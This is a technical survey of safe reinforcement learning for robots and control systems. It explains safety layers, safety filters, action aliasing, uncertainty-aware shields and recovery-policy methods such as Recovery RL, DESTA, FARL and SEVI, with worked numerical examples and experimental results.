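A list of permitted actions suits a valve that is either open or closed, but a motor can apply infinitely many different torques. For such systems Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, proposed the safety layer. It monitors a safety signal c(s), such as a temperature, that must stay at or below a limit C. A model predicts the signal one step after action a:

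c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a

A neural network produces g(s), which lists how strongly each component of the action affects the signal in state s. The dot means multiplying matching components and adding the results. The prediction is linear in the action, but g(s) can vary with the state in complicated ways. Dalal and colleagues trained the network before reinforcement learning began, on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and 10 hidden neurons were enough.

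If the predicted signal exceeds C, the layer moves the action to the nearest one that meets the limit. Because the model is linear, a short formula gives the exact answer:

a* = a − βg(s), where β = max(0, (c(s) + g(s)·a − C) / (g(s)·g(s))).

The numerator is the predicted excess over the limit. If there is no excess, β is zero and the action does not change.

Suppose a cooling system has two controls, and the temperature is 24 °C with a limit of 25 °C. The network estimates that one unit of the first control raises the next temperature by 1 degree and one unit of the second raises it by 2, so g = (1, 2). The task policy proposes a = (2, 1). The predicted temperature is 24 + 2 + 2 = 28 °C, which is 3 degrees over the limit. Since g·g = 1 + 4 = 5, β is 3/5 = 0.6, and the corrected action is (2 − 0.6, 1 − 1.2) = (1.4, −0.2). The new prediction is 24 + 1.4 − 0.4 = 25 °C. The correction changes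 the second control twice as much as the first because the second has twice the effect on temperature.

β is a Lagrange multiplier, but the layer computes it afresh at every step by solving a small problem, whereas PPO-Lagrangian builds up λ over training. With several safety signals, the formula is exact only if no more than one limit requires a correction at a time. Dalal and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable for a robot avoiding obstacles, since usually one obstacle is closest.

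They tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two of them, the agent set the velocity of a ball to follow a moving target inside a bounded region. In the other two, it fired a spaceship's thrusters to reach a target without touching the walls. The learning algorithm was Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, an actor-critic method whose policy outputs a single action for each state. With the safety layer, no violations occurred in any of the ten training runs on any task. Subtracting reward near the boundaries instead led to many violations at all six boundary widths they tried.

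The layer also improved learning. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target. The reward came only at the target and every collision ended the episode, so the other agents rarely got far enough to earn it.

The model's training data mattered more than its measured accuracy. When the researchers held one random action fixed throughout each episode, the model predicted the signal more accurately, but the resulting safety layer was less effective. A policy also visits different states as it learns, so *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for autonomous driving, keeps training the linear model alongside the policy. Dalal and colleagues saw no benefit from doing this in their own tasks.

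### Why one step ahead can be too late

A safety layer with a one-step model can react too late. The rover from the Simplex experiments needs 4 metres to stop from 4 metres per second. Suppose it is driving towards a wall at that speed and a safety layer predicts its distance from the wall 0.1 seconds ahead. When the rover is 3 metres away, it can no longer stop in time, but the predicted distance is 2.6 metres, so the layer does nothing. The layer first predicts a collision when less than 0.4 metres remain. Full braking changes the rover's position by only 1 centimetre in 0.1 seconds, so at a distance of 0.3 metres the projection formula would require a deceleration of 20 metres per second squared, ten times what the brakes can deliver.

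The model's predictions in this example are accurate, so better training would not help. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that keeping every step safe may be intractable in general, because some actions have long-term effects. They limit their claim to physical systems where correcting one or a few steps is enough. They also made the layer intervene early. The ball had to stay between 0 and 1 in each direction, but the layer enforced limits of 0.1 and 0.9. In the spaceship corridor, which was 1 unit wide, the layer kept a margin of 0.05 from each wall. The zero violations they report therefore reflect the layer and the margins together.

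A fixed margin has to be wide enough for the rover's highest speed. If the rover can reach 8 metres per second and needs 16 metres to stop from that speed, the layer would have to keep it 16 metres from every wall, even when it is moving at 1 metre per second and could stop within 25 centimetres.

A better solution is to use as the safety signal the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, d − v²/2a, where d is the distance to the wall. At 4 metres per second and 4.3 metres from the wall, the rover has 0.3 metres to spare. One more step at the same speed would bring this to −0.1, so a one-step check detects the danger while the rover can still stop. If the rover brakes fully instead, the spare distance stays at 0.3 metres.

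The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues applies the same principle. During use, it too checks only whether the next state is in the winning region, because the game solver has already worked out which states allow an escape. For the rover, the braking formula identifies these states. A robot with many joints may have no such formula, and it may have far too many states to solve a game.

### Whether filtering lowers the best attainable reward

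*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not reduce the best attainable return if the filter is permissive enough and the agent trains with it in place. Many researchers have assumed that a filter limits what an agent can achieve, since it stops the agent from trying some actions. A policy that takes no account of the filter may also keep proposing actions that the filter overrides, which makes the system jerk back and forth.

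Their theorem concerns a state-wise limit, and it counts an action as safe if every state the action can lead to lies in the feasible set. A perfect filter φ turns each proposed action a in state s into an executed action φ(s, a), and it has two properties:

- φ(s, a) is always a safe action;
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

To the task policy, the filter and the environment together form a new, filtered environment. By the theorem, no learning algorithm can cause a violation in this environment, whatever actions it proposes. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges here if its conditions on step sizes and exploration still hold. If the same filter stays in place during use, a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment also has a return within ε of that of the best policy that never violates the limit.

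Besides a perfect filter, the theorem assumes that the feasible set is not empty and that every episode starts inside it. Rewards must be bounded, and the rewards, the dynamics and the filter must not change over time. Some further technical conditions keep the probabilities well defined.

The proof compares two ways of choosing the best action. Suppose that in some state braking is worth 2, steering is worth 5 and accelerating is worth 9, counting both immediate reward and later value, but accelerating is unsafe. A planner restricted to safe actions chooses steering, for a value of 5. With a filter that turns acceleration into braking, the three proposals are worth 2, 5 and 2, so the best value is still 5. If the filter turned acceleration into steering, they would be worth 2, 5 and 5, with the same maximum. In general,

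max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE V(s′)] = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γE V(s′)],

where V(s′) is the value of the next state. The two sides are equal because a perfect filter can output every safe action and no others. Repeatedly applying either side to an initial guess for V leads to the same unique solution, so the best value is the same in both problems.

The comparison is with the best policy that never violates the limit, so the delivery robot still earns 6 rather than 7 with a perfect filter. The theorem also covers only the final result, not how quickly an agent reaches it.

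### Safety Gymnasium results with imperfect filters

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two Safety Gymnasium tasks with a simulated car. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed point while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving quickly around a circle inside a square wall. Computing a perfect filter is impractical beyond about six continuous state dimensions, and the sensor readings in these tasks have 72 and 40 dimensions. So they used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and a value function that estimates whether a state is safe.

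They built two filters from these parts. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action if the car stops safely. The value filter only checks whether the learned safety value is above a threshold. They trained the task policies with SAC, in five runs per method. For comparison, they also trained SAC without a filter, ending each episode at the first violation, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which restricts each policy update to keep expected cost within a budget.

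The agent with the rollout filter committed no violations in either task. The value filter's imperfect estimates let some through, but fewer than occurred with SAC or CPO. In the Goal task, both filtered agents matched the return of unfiltered SAC, and CPO needed much longer training to do so. In the Circle task, the agent with the rollout filter learned fastest and got a clearly higher return than all the others. This advantage does not follow from the theorem, since an unfiltered agent could in principle find the same policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter speeds up learning by removing unsafe exploration, much as Dalal and colleagues saw with the spaceship.

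However, the fallback policy needed 2 million training steps of its own, while the task policies were limited to 100,000 and 150,000 steps. The violation counts cover only task-policy training. The rollout filter also requires a simulator that predicts the car's motion accurately at every decision. The experiments are good evidence that a valid filter need not hurt performance, but they do not show how to obtain one for a real robot. FAITH, a learned filter tested on a humanoid robot, relies on the same theorem.

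By the same argument, an agent with an overly cautious filter can reach only the best return among the actions the filter allows. A rover that must stay 16 metres from every wall will never reach a goal 2 metres from one, although it could get there safely at low speed. More training cannot recover this loss, because the agent can never carry out the blocked behaviour in the filtered environment. Oh and colleagues therefore recommend using the most permissive safe filter available.

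### Action aliasing

Even a perfect filter can make it harder for the agent to find the best policy. Suppose that speeds up to 1 are safe and that the reward for speed a is −(a − 0.5)², so the best speed is 0.5. If the policy proposes a speed of 3, a projection filter reduces it to 1, and the agent receives a reward of −0.25. A proposal of 2 would give the same result. A small change in the proposal therefore does not change the reward, so a learner that follows the slope of the reward gets no signal to move towards 0.5.

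*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) calls this action aliasing. When an action has several components, the agent still gets a signal for changes along the boundary of the safe actions, but none for changes perpendicular to it. In the cooling example, the proposals (2, 1) and (3.4, 3.8) both become (1.4, −0.2), so the agent cannot learn from the outcome that the second was much further over the limit. At a corner where two limits meet, a whole wedge of proposals becomes the same action, so even more of the signal is lost.

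The effect on learning depends on whether training treats the filter as part of the environment or part of the policy. If the filter is part of the environment, the learner records its proposed action as the cause of what happened next, which is called action relabelling. An accurate critic then gives the same value to all proposals that lead to the same executed action. If the filter is part of the policy, the critic evaluates only executed actions, and training calculates how a change in the proposal would alter the corrected action. A change perpendicular to the safety boundary would not alter it at all.

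Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best attainable return is the same whether the filter is part of the environment or part of the policy. They also prove that the two arrangements produce identical updates with algorithms such as Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), which samples actions at random and learns values only for states. The arrangements differ for policies that output a single action. When the filter is part of the environment, some signal can remain because an imperfect critic rarely gives exactly equal values to all the aliased proposals. When the filter is part of the policy, critic error cannot restore the lost signal.

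The experimental results are consistent with this analysis. The researchers compared the arrangements on balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use, with seven training runs for each setting. They used A2C and Twin-delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (TD3), whose policy outputs a single action. With TD3, treating the filter as part of the environment gave clearly better results on every task except the pendulum, where the two arrangements performed similarly. Several runs with the filter inside the policy failed to converge.

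The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty, w‖a − a*‖², from the reward whenever the filter changes an action. In the speed example with w = 1, the penalty is 4 for a proposal of 3 and 1 for a proposal of 2, so training favours proposals closer to the safe range. This fits the pendulum experiment by Phan and colleagues, in which controllers learned to avoid unrecoverable actions when trained on penalised proposals, but not when trained on the backup's actions.

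When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward cannot restore the missing derivative. Adding the squared distance directly to the policy's training objective helps, but it moves proposed actions only as far as the boundary. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic to estimate future penalties, which can also move the policy into the interior of the safe range. Both changes improved TD3 on all four tasks, and on each task at least one of them matched or beat putting the filter in the environment with a penalty. These comparisons use the best of four values of w for each method. Placing the filter inside the policy took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

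A penalty can also reduce task performance. On the obstacle course, where the shortest route passes close to the obstacles, every remedy slightly lowered A2C's return. Near a boundary, a policy that samples actions at random will sometimes propose an action that crosses it, so a penalty probably pushes the policy further from the boundary than safety requires.

### A shield with a learned model

A shield usually needs a model of the environment before training starts, but a learned model is least reliable then because the agent has little data. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) try to keep a probabilistic safety guarantee by measuring how uncertain the model is. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here predicts how the state will change after each action, together with a variance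 that is larger where there is little data.

The designer also supplies a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region in which the backup can keep the system indefinitely. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took the proposed action and the backup then ran for a fixed number of steps. For each predicted step, it calculates a region that should contain the true state with high probability. If all these regions lie within the safe states and the last one lies within the invariant set, the agent may take the proposed action. Otherwise the backup acts.

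Greater uncertainty makes this check stricter. Suppose a position must stay below 1 and is predicted to be 0.80. With an allowed risk of 0.0001 per step, the shield adds about 3.72 standard deviations to the prediction to get an upper bound. If the standard deviation is 0.03, the bound is about 0.91 and the position passes, but if it is 0.06, the bound is about 1.02 and the shield switches to the backup.

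The risk of an unsafe episode is at most the sum of the risks of its steps. Over 1,000 steps at 0.0001 each, the total risk is at most 0.1, so an episode stays safe with probability at least 0.9. The proof requires the system to start in the invariant set and the dynamics to be smooth. It also assumes that Gaussian distributions describe the predicted states well enough and that the model's uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, which holds only with high probability.

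The task policy learns without the shield, from short simulated episodes inside the Gaussian-process model, so it can try unsafe actions without damaging anything, and aliasing does not hide their consequences. However, the theorem of Oh and colleagues requires the policy to train in the filtered environment, and this policy does not. At the end of training, the policy was still unsafe on its own, and the shield prevented violations.

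Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten control tasks, with five runs each. The table shows four of them, with average return followed by the probability of staying safe at the end of training. Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding (DMPS) is an earlier shield that was given the exact dynamics and tested without noise or disturbances.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
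|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole with a target velocity | 30.7 / 1.000 | 65.1 / 1.000 | 152.0 / 0.980 | 171.0 / 0.811 |
| Mountain car | 91.3 / 1.000 | 81.2 / 1.000 | −30.4 / 0.995 | 73.2 / 0.884 |
| Hardest obstacle course | 15.5 / 1.000 | 11.3 / 1.000 | 8.6 / 0.924 | 33.4 / 0.000 |
| Hopper | 1,000 / 1.000 | 1,000 / 1.000 | 1,005 / 0.976 | 624 / 0.000 |

At the end of training, the new shield had no safety violations on any of the ten tasks. On seven of them, it also had the best or joint best return among the methods with no violations, although results varied widely between runs on the obstacle courses. Some violations occurred early in training, before the model's uncertainty estimates became reliable, so the guarantee did not hold in practice from the first step.

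On the cartpole task, the shield's caution held the agent's return to less than a fifth of that of PPO-Lagrangian, which was unsafe in about one episode in five. On Hopper, the shield overrode the task policy at every step, so the task policy contributed nothing to the full bonus of 1,000 that the robot collected for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the constant overrides to the difficulty of finding a good backup controller and a large enough invariant set for a system with complicated contact forces.

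*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) applies the same kind of switching to a limit on total cost. The agent follows the task policy as long as the episode's cost so far, plus a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come, is below the limit d. Otherwise it switches to a fallback policy. For example, if the limit is 5 and the cost so far is 2, the agent continues with the task policy when the estimate is 2.5 but switches to the fallback when it is 3.5. If the learned model is well calibrated and the method's other assumptions hold, every training episode satisfies the cost constraint with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses the small failure probability δ. Unlike a shield that blocks every violation, this rule allows the agent to incur some cost.

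Both methods need a fallback that is safe before training begins. Recovery RL instead learns its fallback from data, as a second policy that takes over when risk is high.

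## Recovery RL, where a second policy takes over when risk is high

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) proposed a safety filter for which the designer supplies recorded examples of violations instead of a model of the environment. The filter consists of a cost critic, which estimates how risky a proposed action is, and a recovery policy, which takes over completely when the estimated risk is too high. Otherwise, the task policy controls the robot, and it learns only from reward.

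### Learning risk from recorded violations

The method needs a cost of 1 in any state that breaks the limit and 0 in all other states. A violation ends the episode, as it might on a real robot that has to stop for repairs.

Before the task policy starts learning, the researchers collect a set of transitions, each recording a state, an action, the next state and the cost. The data must include violations but need not show how to do the task. For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent at various points and drove it towards the nearest obstacle. In another task, a gripper has to pull a red block out from among other blocks without toppling any. The researchers steered the gripper towards the red block and added random noise to the controls once it was close, so that it often knocked something over. Violations made up 363 of the 20,000 transitions in the block task and 455 of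 the 8,000 in Navigation 1, one of the navigation tasks. The method therefore still involves violations, but some of them happen at a stage where a person can supervise.

The critic learns from these transitions through a Bellman equation, which defines the risk at one step in terms of the risk at the next:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c)γE[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c is the cost in the current state s, s′ is the next state, a′ is the next action, and γ is a discount factor for risk, separate from the one for reward. If s is a violation, Q is 1. Otherwise, Q is γ times the average risk at the next step, so if a violation is certain to happen k steps from now, Q is γᵏ. Training repeatedly moves the network's estimate towards the right-hand side of the equation. States next to an obstacle get high values first, and the values then spread backwards to the states that lead there. Recovery RL trains two copies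 of the critic and uses the higher estimate, so an error in one copy is less likely to hide a danger.

The next action a′ comes from the whole system, including any later takeover, because the task policy never acts without the filter. The risk estimate therefore depends on the quality of the recovery policy. If the recovery policy learns to steer away from a wall reliably, the estimated risk of approaching the wall falls, and the task policy can go closer.

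The recovery policy also trains on the recorded data before online learning begins. It is meant to choose actions with a low estimated risk, and it has two versions. The model-free version is a neural network that learns to output the lowest-risk action in each state. The model-based version learns to predict how the robot moves. At every step it compares many action sequences, 5 to 15 steps long depending on the task, and executes the first action of the sequence with the lowest total risk.

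### The switch and the two training records

During online training, the task policy proposes an action at every step. The robot executes that action if the critic's estimate for it is at most a threshold ε, and otherwise executes the recovery policy's action.

The algorithm then stores the outcome twice. The task policy learns from a record of the action it proposed, the reward and the next state. The critic and the recovery policy learn from a record of the action the robot executed, the cost and the next state. The task policy, the critic and a model-free recovery policy update after every step, while a model-based one updates at the end of each episode. Thananjeyan and colleagues used SAC for the task policy, but any reinforcement learning algorithm would work.

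The first record uses action relabelling. Suppose a robot next to a wall proposes moving right, towards a goal on the other side, and the recovery policy moves it left instead. Without relabelling, the task policy would learn that moving left took it further from the goal, but nothing about moving right, so it could keep proposing moving right indefinitely. With relabelling, it learns that proposing to move right in this state takes it further from the goal, which is true as long as the filter is there.

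The task policy therefore learns in the filtered dynamics

P_filtered(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, and P(s′ | s, a_rec) otherwise,

where P gives the probability of each next state and a_rec is the recovery policy's action. There is no penalty for triggering a takeover, so the task policy learns to avoid one only if it delays or reduces reward. The recovery policy also ignores which action it is replacing. All rejected proposals in a given state therefore have the same consequences, which is a complete form of the action aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues describe. Relabelling can also bias what the task policy learns, although the experiments below show that leaving it out was much worse.

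The filtered dynamics change during training because the critic and the recovery policy keep learning. The robot may reject a proposal in one episode and execute the same proposal in the same state a few episodes later. The theorem of Oh and colleagues does not cover this case, since it assumes a perfect filter that never changes. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that the usual results for the task policy's algorithm would apply if the filter stayed fixed after pretraining. They leave a formal guarantee for the algorithm they tested to future work.

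*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022), which introduced SEditor, incorrectly states that Recovery RL keeps its critic fixed during online exploration. The published algorithm updates the critic after every step. Thananjeyan and colleagues tested a version with a frozen critic and recovery policy only to measure how much the updates contribute. Yu and colleagues' other criticisms, that Recovery RL needs data collected in advance and a threshold set by hand, are accurate.

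### How far ahead the switch can see

The risk discount γ and the threshold ε determine when the recovery policy takes over. In Navigation 1, γ was 0.8 and ε was 0.3. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps scores 0.8⁵ = 0.328, which is above the threshold, so the recovery policy takes over. At six steps the score is 0.8⁶ = 0.262, so even a perfectly accurate critic would leave the task policy in control.

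Dangers that are unlikely at any one step but persist for a long time are harder to detect. Suppose the robot is safe now, but every later step carries a 2% chance of a violation. Its risk q then satisfies

q = 0.8 × (0.02 + 0.98q),

which gives q = 0.016/0.216 = 0.074. If the present step carried the same 2% chance, the score would be 0.093. Both numbers are far below 0.3, so the recovery policy would never take over. Yet the chance of at least one violation within 100 steps is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. To trigger a takeover at these settings, a steady hazard would have to exceed about 10.7% per step.

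The table shows the same calculation for the settings that Thananjeyan and colleagues chose for each task. These settings are for model-based recovery, except on the surgical robot, where the researchers tested only the model-free version. In "Moving obstacle", the gripper must also avoid a second arm that moves in and out of its workspace.

| Task | γ | ε | Earliest takeover before a certain violation | Score of a steady 2% hazard |
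|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 steps | 0.074 |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 3 steps | 0.036 |
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps | 0.020 |
| Maze from images | 0.6 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 0.029 |
| Block extraction | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps | 0.102 |
| Moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 steps | 0.102 |
| Surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 0.024 |

None of these settings would detect the 2% hazard. They all cover only the next few steps, which was probably enough for Navigation 1 and 2, where each action moves the agent directly and it can turn back at once. The rover from the Simplex experiments could not turn back at once. At 4 metres per second, with 0.1 seconds per step, it covers 2 metres in five steps but needs 4 metres to stop. When it passes its last safe braking point, the wall is still 10 steps away, and a collision at that distance scores only 0.11 with γ = 0.8.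 By the time the recovery policy took over, braking could no longer prevent the crash.

Changing either setting has a drawback. With γ = 0.8, lowering ε to 0.05 would catch the 2% hazard, but the recovery policy would then also take over 13 steps before a certain collision, which could keep the task policy out of places it needs to reach. Raising γ to 0.99 would raise the 2% hazard's score to 0.66, but when Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted their critics for several values of γ, they found that if γ was too high, high risk values spread through so much of the environment that safe states were hard to tell from unsafe ones.

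The discount also affects what ε means. If γ were 1, the critic would estimate the probability that the episode ends in a violation, and ε = 0.3 would cap that probability at 30%. With γ = 0.8, ε does not cap it at 30%, because the 87% hazard above satisfies the limit at every step.

### Tests in simulation and on a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, with ten random seeds for each method. In three of them, an agent that observes only its position moves around obstacles or through a maze. In the fourth, the agent navigates a different maze using only images. The last two are the block extraction tasks, in which tilting any block by 15 degrees or more counts as a violation.

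The physical experiment used the da Vinci Research Kit, a cable-driven surgical robot. Its controls are rather imprecise, so mistakes are likely, and they can damage its delicate, expensive arms. The robot had to use overhead camera images to bring the tip of its arm to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Each method had three training runs.

The researchers compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained version of SAC and with five methods that try to respect the limit:

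- a Lagrangian method that limits the critic's estimate of risk;
- SQRL, which adds a filter to that Lagrangian method and draws new actions from the policy until one has a low enough risk;
- RSPO, which starts with a large penalty on risk and gradually reduces it to zero;
- RCPO, which subtracts the estimated risk from the reward and adjusts its weight during training;
- a fixed penalty, which the algorithm subtracts from the reward after each violation.

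All the methods were based on SAC. The first four constrained baselines also started with the same pretrained risk critic as Recovery RL. The main difference was that they used the critic to train a single policy, whereas Recovery RL used it to decide which of two policies should act.

The measure of success was

(successful episodes so far + 1) / (violations so far + 1).

The Recovery RL paper scores each method by adding one to its successes and one to its violations, then dividing the first by the second, so an agent with 99 successes and 4 violations scores 100/5 = 20. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and 3 times higher on the surgical robot. In general, the baselines completed the tasks about as often but had many more violations. On the moving-obstacle task, however, Recovery RL had fewer successes than the best alternative.

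The ratio can rank methods oddly. An agent with 49 successes and 1 violation scores 25 and ranks above an agent with 99 successes and 4 violations, despite finishing the task half as often. When violations are rare, a single one can halve the score. The ratio also does not show whether a method stayed within its violation limit. Lagrangian training does little to discourage violations within that limit, but the ratio counts them all against the method. Thananjeyan and colleagues reduced this disadvantage by tuning every method to maximise the ratio, and they also plotted successes and violations separately. On the surgical robot, they compared Recovery RL only with unconstrained SAC and the Lagrangian method, so the factor of 3 is based on fewer comparisons than the simulation results.

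On the block extraction tasks, model-based recovery clearly beat the earlier methods, but model-free recovery did not do nearly as well. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensates for errors in the critic. The model-free policy learns to choose the action with the lowest estimated risk in the present state, so it can easily settle on an action whose risk the critic underestimates. The model-based version adds up the estimates over a sequence of predicted states, so one mistaken value matters less. Its disadvantage is that it needs a learned model of the dynamics.

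### What happens without each component

The researchers then removed parts of the system one at a time on the block extraction task. Without relabelling, the robot rarely completed the task. Performance was also much worse when the critic and the recovery policy were not pretrained. Freezing both after pretraining reduced performance far less, which suggests that the filter learned about danger mostly from the recorded data.

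Recovery RL still performed well with 1,000 recorded transitions instead of 20,000, and deteriorated significantly only with fewer than that. If violations were equally common in both sets, the smaller one contained only about 18. This result comes from a single task, in which most violations involve a gripper toppling a block. A robot that can fail in many different ways might need many more examples.

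Recovery RL also seemed easier to tune than the alternatives on this task. With γ fixed, it had relatively few violations across a range of ε values, whereas the results of the Lagrangian, RCPO and fixed-penalty methods depended strongly on the size of the penalty.

To find out why violations still happened, Thananjeyan and colleagues counted how many occurred while the recovery policy was in control. With model-based recovery, the share was 98% in block extraction, 86% in the maze and 58% in the image maze, but only 27% with the moving obstacle. With model-free recovery, the shares on the same tasks were 95%, 83%, 72% and 55%. On the surgical robot, the share was 0%, so the critic had failed to flag any of the actions that led to a collision.

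The researchers find the high shares encouraging because the system could call a human supervisor when the critic recognises danger but the recovery policy cannot escape it. But the shares do not show that the critic gave enough warning. When the recovery policy takes over too late, as in the rover example, the violation counts as a failure of that policy, even if no policy could have prevented it. A person called at the same moment would often be too late as well.

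### Learning when an intervention is worthwhile

Recovery RL uses a fixed rule to switch policies. *DESTA* (Mguni, Islam and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a policy to make that decision. Its system has a task policy, a safety policy that proposes an alternative action, and an intervention policy that chooses between the two. The safety and intervention policies together form the safety agent, which is trained to minimise total future safety costs plus a fixed cost for each intervention.

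A penalty for each intervention stops the safety agent from taking over permanently. In one test, this penalty was 5, and each step in an unsafe zone had a 50% chance of a penalty of 100. Intervening was worthwhile if it prevented one such step, which reduced the expected penalty by 50, but not if it reduced the expected penalty by only 3.

This rule compares the two available actions, whereas Recovery RL considers only the risk of the task policy's action. Suppose a robot is on ice and has a 40% chance of falling whatever it does. With ε = 0.3, Recovery RL may hand control to the recovery policy even though this does not help. DESTA's safety agent would gain nothing by intervening, so it should leave the task policy in control. The designer still has to choose a number, but it is the penalty for an intervention instead of the threshold. Mguni and colleagues set this penalty to 5, 0.5 and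 0.1 in their three main tests.

In theory, the intervention policy only needs to compare the estimated values of intervening and not intervening. Training became unstable when the researchers tried to learn these values and the intervention policy at the same time, so they trained the intervention policy with SAC instead. Their convergence proofs cover a form of Q-learning, including a version whose value estimates are weighted sums of fixed features, but not the neural networks used in the experiments.

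In the test with the unsafe zone, an agent had to navigate a network of one-way paths, where the shortest route crossed the zone. DESTA learned the shortest safe route sooner than PPO, SAC, CPO and Lagrangian methods, with five seeds per method. It also had the lowest safety costs in Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft must not drift too far sideways, and in Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a grid with dangerous squares. In a separate experiment on the route-finding task, Mguni and colleagues added a safety agent to a policy that SAC had trained on reward alone. The combined system avoided the unsafe zone and still reached the goal quickly. These tasks are small, and the researchers did not compare DESTA with Recovery RL, so the results do not show whether learning when to intervene works better than intervening at a risk threshold.

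### Looking a few steps ahead with a world model

Two systems from 2026 adapt Recovery RL to robots that learn manipulation tasks on real hardware. Both train the recovery policy from human demonstrations and keep it fixed while the task policy learns. They store the recovery policy's actions as executed, without relabelling.

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) takes a task policy that has already learned from demonstrations and improves it through online practice. The goal is to prevent failures that would require a person to step in, such as a broken object or a ball that rolls out of reach. The system, FARL, replaces Recovery RL's critic with a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state and whether it involves a failure. Before each action, FARL uses this model to simulate the task policy for a few steps and adds up the predicted failures, with later ones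 counting for less. If the total exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts. The world model stays fixed during online training, but FARL's decision about a given action can still change because the simulated steps follow the current task policy, which is still learning.

For a real task, a person teleoperates the robot to record 40 to 80 trajectories each of completing the task, recovering from near-failures and failing. This takes 30 to 60 minutes in total.

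Li and colleagues first compared FARL with Uni-O4, the method they used to train the task policy, which has no protection against failure. On four simulated tasks with a robot arm, FARL had 43.6% fewer episodes with failures on average over a million steps of online training. They then put a critic like Recovery RL's in place of the world model. Failures rose on all four tasks:

| Simulated task | Failed episodes with FARL | Failed episodes with Recovery RL's critic | Increase |
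|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a puck within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 32% |
| Hitting a ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 92% |
| Pushing a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 25% |
| Pushing an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 14% |

The largest increase was in the rolling-ball task, where a failure can occur some time after the action that caused it. In the vase task, FARL's results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. The system still had hundreds or thousands of failed episodes per task, which would be far too many on a real robot.

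The physical tests were much shorter, at 50 episodes per task. A Franka robot arm pushed a supposedly fragile object around a wall, pushed an object while a person moved a decorative flower into its way, and kicked a ball on uneven artificial turf. Li and colleagues report 73.1% fewer failures than with Uni-O4 and an average performance gain of 11.3%.

The second number matches the average increase in FARL's own return between the start and end of online training, not an advantage over Uni-O4. By the same calculation, Uni-O4's return rose by about 15%, although it started lower on every task. After training, FARL had a higher return than Uni-O4 when the person moved the flower (385 against 308) and with the ball (639 against 616), but a slightly lower one with the fragile object (364 against 369). The evidence that FARL fails less often is therefore stronger than the evidence that it performs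 better.

Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why replacing risky actions could improve learning. Their proof assumes that safe actions are, on average, better for the task than risky ones by a fixed margin, and that the recovery policy nearly always chooses a safe action. The first assumption holds if a failure ruins the task. It may not hold when a risky shortcut usually works, which is when reward and safety conflict most.

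### Taking over when the critic is uncertain

A learned critic can give a low risk estimate just because its training data included nothing like the current situation. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) addresses this by having the recovery policy take over when the estimated risk is high or when too little evidence supports the estimate.

Their critic outputs four numbers for each proposed action. One of them, m, gives the estimated risk after conversion to a probability. The other three, ν, α and β, describe how much evidence supports m, and they give an uncertainty of

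β / (ν(α − 1)).

A larger ν means more evidence. If α = 2 and β = 1, for example, the uncertainty is 0.5 when ν = 2 and 0.25 when ν = 4. The uncertainty threshold in the USB task was 0.45, so the recovery policy would take over in the first case, however low the estimated risk. Training penalizes the critic for combining strong evidence with a wrong prediction, which discourages overconfidence. One pass through the network produces both the risk and the uncertainty. On the real robot, this took 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 8.2 milliseconds for a group of five critics whose disagreement measured uncertainty.

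To check that the uncertainty reflects a lack of data, Shithil and Liu trained critics on 20, 100 and 200 recorded failures from one area where the robot tends to get stuck. The uncertainty in that area fell consistently as the number of examples increased.

SEVI also looks much further ahead than Recovery RL did in its original tests. Its risk discount is 0.99 and its risk threshold in the USB task is 0.65, so an accurate critic would trigger a takeover up to 42 steps before an inevitable violation, or about four seconds at the robot's ten decisions a second. Shithil and Liu set both thresholds before online training, using 50 successful and 50 failed test runs. Raising or lowering both by 20% changed the success rate by less than 5% in this task.

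Shithil and Liu trained the recovery policy on 200 trajectories in which a person steered the robot away from a near-failure. They used a version of TD3 that keeps the policy close to the demonstrated actions. They did not let the policy learn online because it would have had to explore in situations where a mistake could damage the robot.

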